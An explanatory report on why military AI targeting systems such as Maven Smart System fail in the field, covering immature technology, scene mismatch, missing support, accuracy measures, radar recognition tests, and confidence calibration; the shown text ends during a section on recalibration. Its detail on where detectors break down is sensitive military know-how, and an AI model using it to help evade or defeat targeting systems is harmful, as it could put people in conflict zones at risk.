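# Why military AI fails in the field: immature technology, unfamiliar scenes and missing support

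## What the three faults are and where they enter a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out targets in imagery, steer drones and help staffs plan operations. US forces used one such system, Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that was ten times as many as they could have struck before they had the system.

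Military AI systems often do worse in the field than in trials, for three kinds of reasons. The technology may be immature, meaning that nobody has yet shown it to work in the conditions where soldiers will use it. The scenes in the field may differ from those its developers used to build it. The system may also lack the support it needs: current data, power, cooling, computing, communications and trained people. These faults enter at different points between the camera and the decision, so it helps to follow one picture through the whole system.

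### From camera to decision

A drone flies along a valley road, and its camera records a truck-sized shape at the edge of a wood. The picture is useful only if the shape covers enough pixels and stands out from the trees in light or heat. The picture then has to reach a computer. The drone can carry one, which adds weight, uses battery power and requires cooling, or it can send the picture by radio to a computer on the ground, but an enemy can jam the link.

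The computer receives the picture as a grid of numbers. A recognition model turns the grid into a short list of boxes around parts of the picture, each with a label such as "missile launcher" and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the pattern fits the label. Someone has set a threshold, and only boxes that score above it go forward. This stage needs a processor that can keep up with the video and a stock of training pictures that resemble this one. The second requirement is harder to check from the outside.

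The operator then reviews the detection. In Maven, as CSIS describes it, the detection appears inside a yellow box on the screen, and a human analyst confirms or rejects its label. The analyst can do this better with other evidence, such as radar, intercepted signals or last month's satellite pass, and with the site's entry in the targeting database, the official record of sites' locations and functions from which planners draw strike lists. This takes time, training, a working network and up-to-date records. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US Central Command's preliminary assessment pointed to an outdated record in the strike on a school in Minab.

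Several steps remain between a confirmed detection and a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises, lists the steps that soldiers practice: find potential targets, identify them, locate them, filter them down to the lawful ones, rank them, assign them to firing units, and fire. The recognition model finds potential targets and does part of the identification. Later in the process, software can compare the aircraft or launchers within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, while a commander has to know where friendly troops and civilians are. After the strike, analysts judge the damage from new pictures, and the cycle begins again.

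Armies put a model at the front of this chain because there is too much imagery for analysts to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. An analyst can discard a box that the model mistakenly draws around a tractor, but when the model misses a launcher, no box appears and nobody later in the chain has anything to correct.

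### How a recognition model learns, and how to score it

People first label thousands of pictures by drawing a box around each launcher and typing in its name. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, then predicts what each picture contains. Training software compares each prediction with the human label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until most predictions match the labels. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like, so the weights come to encode whatever separates launchers from everything else in those particular pictures, which can include the color of the sand or the drone's altitude.

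Developers then score the model on pictures they held back from training. If those came from the same flights as the training pictures, a high score means that the model works on similar pictures, but it is weak evidence that the model will work anywhere else.

Scoring relies mainly on three measures. Recall is the share of real targets that a system finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks as targets. Precision is the share of its reported targets that are real. Lowering the threshold for reporting a box raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so a figure for one means little without the other.

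Precision is the slippery one, because it depends on how common targets are. Take an invented model with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and give it 10,000 squares of imagery, of which 100 contain a launcher. It finds 90 launchers. It also marks 198 of the 9,900 empty squares, so fewer than a third of its reports are real. Now give the same model 10,000 squares of which 2,000 contain a launcher. It finds 1,800 and raises 160 false alarms, and about 92% of its reports are real. In general, with recall R, false-alarm rate F and a share b of squares that contain a target,

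precision = R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b)).

The model was the same in both cases. A trial range packed with targets will therefore make a system look better than it will look in countryside where targets are rare, even if the model performs equally well in both places.

An AI system usually performs somewhat worse outside the conditions it was built for. It is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions move only slightly outside that range. For example, a brittle model trained on July pictures of a launcher may miss it in January with snow on the roof, while a soldier who learned to spot it in July would probably still recognize it. The model's average score on July pictures would not reveal this weakness.

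### The three faults

Immaturity enters during design and testing, before the chain exists, and can affect any link. The recognition model may work well while the screen is confusing, or the software may crash when two units share it. A system is mature to the extent that people have shown it works, and an operational test, in which ordinary users try it in realistic conditions, shows more than a laboratory test or a demonstration by the maker's engineers. *AI & Military Procurement* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, warned that fielding AI before it is ready could make soldiers complacent, produce inaccurate predictions and tempt users to game the system. It also listed image recognition among the techniques that already worked very well. That may have been fair for image recognition in general, but it doesn't establish how mature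 a particular detector is when used with a thermal camera in fog.

Scene mismatch enters between the sensor and the model. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. In scene mismatch, the difference lies in what the sensor picks up, such as new terrain, weather, viewing angles or equipment. The output can be wrong even when the camera and processor work properly, because the model's weights encode patterns from other scenes. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne's exercises encountered a mild case. Probasco reports that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, though it still worked, and went to the developers, who improved it across different weather conditions.

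They could do that because the developers were at hand, working in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. Without such help, the third fault appears, which is missing supporting conditions. It can break the chain at any point, through a flat battery at the sensor, a jammed link to the model or an old record in front of the analyst. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a scholarly article on military automation, argues that commercial AI succeeds within favorable institutional circumstances that war may not supply. A retailer that predicts its customers' next purchase has steady power and finds out within days whether it was right, while a battalion under fire cannot count on either.

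Armed forces know about the problem. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that computing is one of the department's biggest challenges. He said the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data and also wants computers in containers close to the fighting. Military AI also needs trained people, and Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes the US Army's plan to build Maven into its courses.

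The three faults can overlap. A detector that no one has tried in snow is immature for winter use, and when it fails in snow the cause is also scene mismatch. A thought experiment can separate most cases. Suppose the failing system went back to the ground where its developers trained it, with full power, good links and current data. If it still failed, it would be immature. If it worked there but failed at the front even with all its support in place, the cause would be the unfamiliar scene. If restoring the link or correcting the records immediately fixed it, the cause would be missing support. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Immature technology needs more engineering, scene mismatch needs new training pictures, and missing support needs generators, radios, clerks and instructors.

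In practice the faults occur together. In a hypothetical case, a brigade receives software for finding rocket launchers in drone video. The maker trained it on summer footage from a dry range and demonstrated it there with its own engineers operating it. In January the brigade uses it over snowy farmland, where the model misses two launchers with snow on their roofs and marks a grain trailer as a launcher. Jamming has reduced the video to one still picture every few seconds, so the analyst does not see the farmer hitch the trailer to a tractor. The analyst then looks up the farmyard in the targeting database, which still lists it as the ammunition depot it was eleven years ago.

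The box and the old record now seem to confirm each other, so the record looks current and the box looks believable. The software also draws the same yellow box for a score of 0.55 as for a score of 0.95. The maker's engineers had learned to work around this flaw, but a trial with an ordinary crew would have exposed it. Either winter training pictures or a corrected database might have spared the farmyard, but only the pictures would have helped to find the launchers.

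### Four kinds of system, and a phrase with two meanings

"Scene matching" has two unrelated meanings in this field. It can mean the fit between the scenes a model was built on and those it is used in. In older writing on navigation, it often means comparing a camera image with a stored map or satellite image to work out where a vehicle is. From here on, "scene mismatch" means a poor fit in the first sense, and "map matching" means the second. A drone that navigates by map matching can also suffer a scene mismatch, for example when snow has covered the fields in its stored image.

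Map matching compares a picture with a map to work out a position, and is mainly useful when jamming has blocked satellite navigation. A recognition model draws labeled boxes around objects in a picture. A decision-support platform, by contrast, is mostly ordinary software that gathers feeds from many sources, shows them on one map and carries a request from analyst to commander to firing unit. Its weak point is the quality of the data it receives.

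Language models, the fourth kind, produce text in response to text, and vision-language models also accept images. CSIS notes that developers often train recognition models on specialized data for a specific task, whereas language models learn from a broad range of web text, books and code. Inside a targeting platform, a language model can answer an analyst's questions in plain English or look for patterns in thousands of detections. When it looks for patterns, it works from the recognition model's output, including the false alarms.

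News reports often call all four "the AI." A claim that AI chose a target could mean that a model drew a box around it, that a platform ranked it on a list, or that a chatbot summarized a file about it. Each of these can go wrong in a different way.

### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-assisted intelligence and targeting platform. The government owns it and Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 as a narrow experiment. At the time, analysts searched drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). Google was an early partner but left after its employees protested.

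"Maven" now refers to both a wider program and a platform. The program includes recognition models that find objects in imagery. The platform displays what those models find, along with much other data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Language models came later, and Klare writes that commanders can use them to generate lists of targets by type, rank the targets by importance and draw up new lists once damage reports come in.

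Maven's use has spread quickly. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Mazol said at a conference covered by Harper. Every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run operations, was already using it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Since October 1, a new license has opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. Before that, Terrill reports, only certain commands could reach it, and only over a secret-level network. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

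Allies are also buying Maven. NATO acquired it for its supreme headquarters in Europe in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to the Polish news report *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* (TVN24). Poland signed its own contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The contract is worth $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish military (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

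User counts measure how widely Maven has spread, and that spread is uneven. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official had declined to discuss whether all the combatant commands could use the newest features. The best public evidence of a benefit concerns speed and staffing. Probasco found that in exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Pentagon officials credit the platform with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war. Pigman notes that both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well it performed there.

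## Why recognition accuracy falls when the scene changes

Maven's first recognition models learned mainly from drone video of the Middle East, because American drones flew there every day. When US forces used the models in the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of *Project Maven*, a 2026 history of the program. She told The Wire China that the objects were different and the background was mostly green. On her account, accuracy fell because the new images didn't resemble the ones the models had learned from.

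### Three ways the data can change

Write x for a picture and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that picture with that label. In a distribution shift, the field has a different P(x, y) from the training set. Splitting the distribution into factors shows where the difference can lie:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the probability that label y is correct for picture x.

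The distribution of inputs, P(x), may change while the correct label for any given picture stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and most scene mismatch is of this kind. For example, the launcher with snow on its roof is still a launcher, but the model was trained on few pictures like it.

The proportion of each type of target, P(y), may change while each type looks the same, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose half the vehicles on a training range were tanks, and the model is now used on a supply road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. If a blurred shape could be a tank or a truck, guessing "tank" was reasonable on the range but is usually wrong on the road.

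Finally, the correct label for the same input may change, so that P(y | x) is different. Suppose a model has learned to mark one type of tank as hostile, and a friendly brigade then captures thirty of them and drives them back into battle. The captured tanks look the same as before, but their correct label is now "friendly". Neither a sharper camera nor more of the old data can help.

A war zone can easily change in several of these ways at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods in more than 100,000 experiments on 168 pairs of training and test sets, including satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. Several changes together usually reduced accuracy more than a single change did. But when one change was much harder for the models to handle than the rest, it largely determined the accuracy,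 and the easier ones had little further effect. This is a reason for developers with little time before deployment to find the worst change and work on it first.

### What theory promises

The standard mathematical result on this problem comes from Ben-David and colleagues. It limits how badly a model can do in a new setting. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), a paper on text analysis that builds on the result, gives it in this form (with β where λ stands here):

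error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½ d + λ

Error here means the share of pictures that the model labels wrongly. The second term, d, measures the distance between the old and new settings. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that d is twice the largest change between the settings in how often any two models of the same family disagree with each other. If two models agree about nearly every picture in the desert but often disagree in the jungle, the settings are far apart for models of that family.

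The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best shared model, the single model whose errors in the two settings add up to the least. The captured tanks show why the bound must include this term. If they make up 5% of the pictures in each setting, any single model, however well trained, must be wrong about them in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 5%.

If a model errs on 4% of its old pictures, the change in disagreement is 20 percentage points and λ is 6% (all invented numbers), the model will err on at most 30% of the new pictures. The true figure could be 5%, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) calls the bound loose because it does not account for any attempt to adapt the model. The bound is uninformative when the three terms add up to more than 100%.

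It also has a more practical weakness. A developer can estimate d from unlabeled pictures, so a few reconnaissance flights over the new area would be enough. Estimating λ requires correct labels from the new area, which the developer lacks. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that nobody can estimate this term in advance, and that adaptation may fail even when the distance between the two sets of inputs is zero. Some methods try to shrink the distance by training a network until both settings look alike in its internal features. But making jungle and desert look alike can also erase the features that distinguish a truck from a hut. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) points to evidence that one well-known method of this type made the best shared error much higher than in an ordinary pretrained network.

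Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that, for ordinary training, the extra loss in a new setting is at most L times the distance between the settings, plus a remainder. L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes, so a model with a large L may be brittle. The researchers also construct a case in which the loss grows in proportion to the distance, so no better proof can remove that dependence. They cite earlier work showing that reliable learning is generally impossible when developers know nothing about the coming shift.

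### Why rare targets magnify the loss

Both results concern average error or loss, and averages hide the mistakes that matter when targets are rare. If 10 of 10,000 image tiles contain a target, a model with 90% recall finds 9 of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also marks about 100 of the 9,990 empty tiles. Its precision is therefore 9 out of about 109, or about 8%, and an analyst has to check about 12 marked tiles for each real target found.

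Now the scene changes, and recall falls to 60% while the false-alarm rate rises to 3%. The model finds 6 targets and marks about 300 empty tiles, so its precision is 6 out of 306, or about 2%. The analyst looks at about 51 boxes for each real target found. At half a minute per box, the analyst spends more than two and a half hours instead of just under one, and finds three fewer targets.

Most of the loss in precision comes from the rise in false alarms. The fall in recall alone would leave precision at nearly 6%, while the rise in false alarms alone would reduce it to 3%. In a test report, however, a rise in false alarms from 1% to 3% looks trivial next to a fall in recall from 90% to 60%. The operators could raise the threshold until the false alarm rate is back at 1%, but recall would then drop below 60%.

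Overall accuracy, the share of all tiles that the model gets right, barely reflects any of this, falling only from 99% to 97%. A program that never reported a target would score 99.9%.

### What Maven's accuracy figures leave open

The same model in the same scene can thus be 99%, 90% or 8% accurate, depending on the measure. That makes the public figures for Maven hard to interpret. The most familiar ones come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven could correctly identify objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

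Those figures are now old, and the ones in Manson's book are from an even earlier period. A review of the book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), says that the models' success rates dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that scores fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine. The models could not recognize objects in snow and had trouble with tanks, especially damaged ones. An experimental Air Force system that was about 25% accurate in real conditions in 2021 had also learned from the wrong data, according to the general who described it.

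None of these accounts defines accuracy or lists the objects to be identified. "Correctly identify" could mean recall, precision, or the share of detected objects that the model named correctly. The choice of objects matters because telling a vehicle from a rock is much easier than telling one armored vehicle from another. Recall also depends on whether one counts frames or objects. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that Maven's early models processed every frame of video separately, so boxes flickered on and off over the same object. A model that detects a truck in one frame out of three has a recall of 33% by frames and 100% by trucks.

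The comparison with human analysts is also incomplete, because Military Times gives the model's score in bad weather but not the analysts'. Analysts see less in fog too, so part of the model's drop below 30% may come from fog that nobody could have seen through. According to Manson, Maven's own team struggled with this comparison because it had no baseline for human performance. Its members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since a model can search areas that no human staff could cover and leave the checking to people.

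*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, describes a test in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. Maven found him in less than a second on the same video. During a raid in Somalia, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Yet in that same early period, according to the review, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, which puts its precision below 50%. A tool like this can be valuable alongside a human analyst even when it is far too unreliable to replace one.

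Perhaps the most informative number is Maven's rate of false detections, though nobody called it accuracy. Long after the system had begun work in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections for every square kilometer it assessed, according to the 2026 review, or 1,000 over an area ten kilometers by ten. A commander can use this rate to estimate how many analysts and hours are needed to check the detections, but it doesn't show how many real targets the system missed.

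More recent reporting has fewer numbers. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its developers have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still well short of what anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

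### Controlled tests on radar images

Wartime figures reflect the combined effects of weather, terrain, equipment and hurry. Researchers working with radar images can separate some of these effects because they know which vehicle stood where and can change one condition at a time. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. Unlike ordinary cameras, it works at night and through cloud.

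The main test in this field for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that American defense agencies released in the 1990s. Nearly all the images come from one grassy site. In the standard test, a model trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then identifies vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, criticizes researchers' reliance on this single accuracy figure, which doesn't show whether a method generalizes.

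Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the center of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently had its own texture, which the network could use in place of the vehicle. Researchers had warned of this as early as 2004, but *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

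Liu and colleagues built a larger replacement. They parked 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and flew a drone-mounted radar around them at four depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down). They used two frequency bands and four polarizations (orientations of the radio wave). They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems, so the usable number is about 97,000. Liu and colleagues then tested ten recognition models, first on images like those in training and then with one condition changed. The table gives the best score from any of the ten. Guessing would score about 2.5%.

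| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Radar band (X to Ku) | 89.2% |
| Polarization | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| Terrain, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% |

Accuracy fell relatively little when the sensor's settings changed, but it fell drastically when the viewpoint or terrain changed. The table overstates how well any single model did, because different models scored best in different rows. A network called ConvNeXt scored 96.0% with nothing changed but 16.5% on new terrain. Even the 96.0% may be too high, because Liu and colleagues divided the images between training and test at random, and Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighboring directions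 are nearly identical.

Shaya repeated the blackout test on this newer collection. With nothing else changed, a network could name the vehicle 63% of the time without seeing it. He then tested his network on both familiar and new terrain. It scored 96.8% on new images from the terrain it had trained on and 22.8% on images from other terrain. When he trained and tested it on only a square around the vehicle, its score on new terrain rose to 30.8%. The background had helped the network on familiar terrain but misled it elsewhere.

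That explains only 8 points of a 74-point fall. Some of the rest may come from the ground still in view, since Shaya's square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle filled about 45. Vehicles also look different in a radar image when a building's shadow falls on them or the echo from a nearby tree overlaps theirs. Lack of data can't be the main cause, because the same training images gave almost 97% accuracy on familiar terrain.

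In his experiments on angle, Shaya trained every network on the same number of images and varied only the angles they came from. Accuracy depended mostly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, averaging 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. This is probably because shadows get shorter as the radar points down more steeply, and different parts of the vehicle send back the strongest echoes, but Shaya did not test this explanation.

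He also simulated a common situation in intelligence work, in which an army has pictures of most vehicles from most angles but with a few gaps. At a gap of 45 degrees, networks identified 22% of vehicles correctly when they had no pictures of any vehicle at the test angle. When they had such pictures for thirty of the forty types, their accuracy on the other ten fell to 9%. They misidentified nine out of ten images of those ten types as one of the thirty they had pictures of from that angle.

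These tests are harder than war in one respect, because a network gets no credit if it confuses two brands of minibus, although a commander may only need to know that a vehicle is there. But several conditions were easier than in war. Liu and colleagues collected most of their images on dry nights with light wind, they kept the vehicles apart, and no enemy was trying to hide them.

### What the remedies achieve

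The obvious remedy is to collect pictures of the new place. Liu and colleagues found that when training images resembled the test images, each doubling of their number raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so the first thousand images helped much more than the tenth thousand. Shaya's work on angle suggests that variety alone is a poor goal for a small collection. Networks trained on images from 30 degrees scored 71% at 45 degrees, but dropped to 64% when he replaced half of those images with ones from 15 degrees, further from the test angle. He used only 230 images for each vehicle type, and a larger collection might give different results.

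Collecting and labeling images is slow and expensive. One Maven model might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to the 2026 review. Manson says the team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label the images, but their work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the project, now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. When the team wanted data for finding submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

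Developers can also add variety to their training images. They can flip, recolor or distort the pictures they already have, which researchers call augmentation. Among the 26 methods that Jeon and colleagues compared, these simple changes did best overall, ahead of methods designed specifically for distribution shift. Generating images from three-dimensional computer models takes more work. For radar, Liu and colleagues note that simulated images differ from real ones in their background, in how the vehicle reflects and in their grainy noise. Shaya thinks simulation could fill gaps in a library of angles but warns that the difference between simulated and real images would need its own tests. Until someone runs them, developers won't know how well a model trained on simulated launchers recognizes real ones.

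Accuracy can improve somewhat without new pictures. Cropping out the background gained Shaya's network 8 points on new terrain. In the terrain row of Liu and colleagues' table, the best model had learned to outline the vehicle as well as name it. It scored 33.6%, compared with 16.5% for ConvNeXt, but was still wrong about two-thirds of the time. Shaya's crop relied on boxes that people had drawn, whereas software in the field has to find the vehicle before it can crop around it.

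Large pretrained models have attracted the most hope as a remedy. A model first learns from many unlabeled images, and developers then adapt it with a few labeled ones. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 320,000 radar images. With few labels, it reached 98.7% accuracy on MSTAR and 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR. In a harder test with only one labeled example of each vehicle, its training method raised accuracy on MSTAR from 72% to 93%. This is a real advance for an army that has plenty of images but few people to label them.

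It is weaker evidence about new scenes, because the model had already studied the same vehicles on the same ground. The 320,000 training images included 68,000 from ATRNet-STAR and 12,000 from MSTAR, although the developers left out the test images. Shaya tested the previous version, SARATR-X, and found that it relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. It scored 16.8% on new terrain. He suspects that learning to fill in missing patches of radar images teaches a model a lot about the texture of the ground. Jeon and colleagues saw a comparable pattern in general-purpose vision-language models, which did well on simple pictures and much worse on complicated real ones. The models they compared, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier.

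Developers can also train for the worst case. One method, distributionally robust optimization, chooses the model that does best against the most damaging shift within a set distance of the training data. Li and colleagues show that if the distance is too small, the method doesn't cover the real shift, and if it is too large, the model becomes needlessly cautious everywhere. The method works best when developers know how large the shift will be. A rival method can do better when they know the shift's direction but badly underestimate its size. An army that trains a model in July and knows it will be used in winter seems to be in a similar position. However, Li and colleagues tested the idea on problems of stocking and shipping goods, so its value for finding launchers in snow is uncertain.

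The remaining remedy, retraining in the theater of war, has the best record in practice. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not ready for snow or for Russian tanks. Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that American staff gathered new satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better models, some of them overnight. The long column of Russian armor on the road to Kyiv gave them the many real targets they needed, in the open and in the right season. Scores that had sunk to between 10% and 30% began to recover. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its best day it passed 267.

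Manson gives no score for the models after retraining, and the figure of 267 measures output. It also reflects more satellites, more practice and a staff that had learned which models to ignore. Maven had more than 1,500 models in 2021 and 2022, and the Americans kept about two dozen of them for Ukraine. Still, the models went from nearly useless to useful within months, and no other remedy described here has matched that outside a laboratory.

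Manson observes that retraining took time, and that armies want AI in large part for speed in the opening days of a war. The Americans could tolerate the delay in 2022 because they were not themselves under attack. They also had working data links and suppliers they could reach. Forces defending Taiwan might have none of these advantages, and they might not be able to collect images of the Chinese fleet beforehand.

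Shaya proposes a modest rule for the period before retraining catches up. The radar's angle is always recorded, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each type of vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This doesn't require a better model, but it does require a numerical measure of how unfamiliar the image is. An aircraft's log records the angle, but not whether the trees are unfamiliar or the paint is fresh.

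## Confident errors and attempts to detect unfamiliar inputs

A recognition model already attaches a confidence score to every box it draws, so the easiest way to detect unfamiliar pictures is to have software send low-scoring boxes to an analyst and report the rest. This method can miss some unfamiliar pictures. Scores often fall when a picture is unlike anything in the training data, but they can also stay high because of the way the model calculates them.

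### How scores become a confidence figure

A classifier first gives each label a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores z₁ to z_K into shares that add up to 1:

share of label k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The model outputs the label with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. If the raw scores are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "hut", the model outputs "launcher" with 87% confidence.

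Suppose the camera picks up something that fits all three labels badly, and the raw scores are −6, −8 and −10. The confidence is again 87%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. "Launcher" fits poorly, but better than the other two labels. Developers can add a "background" label for everything else, but the model learns what background looks like from the same training pictures.

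Training also raises confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still improve its score by making it more confident. They compared a small network of a 1998 design with a much larger modern one. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, even on test pictures similar to its training pictures.

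A network doesn't necessarily become less confident as inputs move further from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, within each of which every raw score is a linear function of the input. When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the result eventually stays in one region, where the raw score of label k is α × a_k + b_k. The score of the label with the largest a then exceeds the others by a margin that grows with α, so the network's confidence in that label approaches 100%.

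Real images can't go that far from the training data because pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The theorem does show that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs get farther from the training data. Some other designs do make it fall. For example, a network that scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples divides its confidence almost evenly among the labels when the input is far from all of them.

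### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example is the experimental US Air Force system mentioned earlier (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the test, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program first worked with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was 90% confident even though it was right only about 25% of the time, and he found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

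The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. The angle is a plausible cause, since changing the angle alone ruined accuracy in the radar tests. Defense One doesn't give the number of pictures or the program's accuracy on the first sensor. It does explain that better training data was hard to find because few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, as a car company can with pedestrians.

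The program was experimental and is now five years old, so its 25% result is weak evidence about the detectors that armies use today. The gap between 25% and 90% is still a useful example of how a confidence figure can mislead an operator.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 80%, 80 should be correct. In the notation of Guo and colleagues' definition, for every p between 0 and 1,

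P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

To measure how far a model falls short, testers sort its n answers into M bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n_m in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

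Simpson's figures allow a rough calculation of the ECE. If every answer had a confidence of 90%, all of them would fall into one bin, and the ECE would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. If the scores varied around an average of 90%, the ECE would be at least as large, because gaps in different bins can't cancel out.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 90%, but only 25 are correct. An operator accepts every answer scored above 80% and sends the rest to an analyst. If every score is 90%, she accepts all 100 answers, expecting about 10 errors but getting 75, and the analyst receives nothing to check. If the scores vary but still average 90%, at least half must be above 80%, so she accepts at least 50 answers. At least half of the answers she accepts are wrong, even if they include all 25 correct ones.

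Good calibration would not be enough for her either. A model that reported 25% confidence for every answer would have been perfectly calibrated in this test, but she could not have used its scores to tell a good answer from a bad one. Correct answers would need to score higher than wrong ones. Abstention depends on that order, which recalibration does not address because it adjusts the level of the scores.

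### Recalibration

The usual method is temperature scaling. Developers divide all the raw scores by a number T, the temperature. They choose the T that makes the resulting shares best fit the true labels on a set of pictures kept out of training. Dividing by T never changes the answer, but a T above 1 lowers the confidence in it. With T = 2, the raw scores 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence in "launcher" drops from 87% to 67%. Guo and colleagues found this simple correction surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

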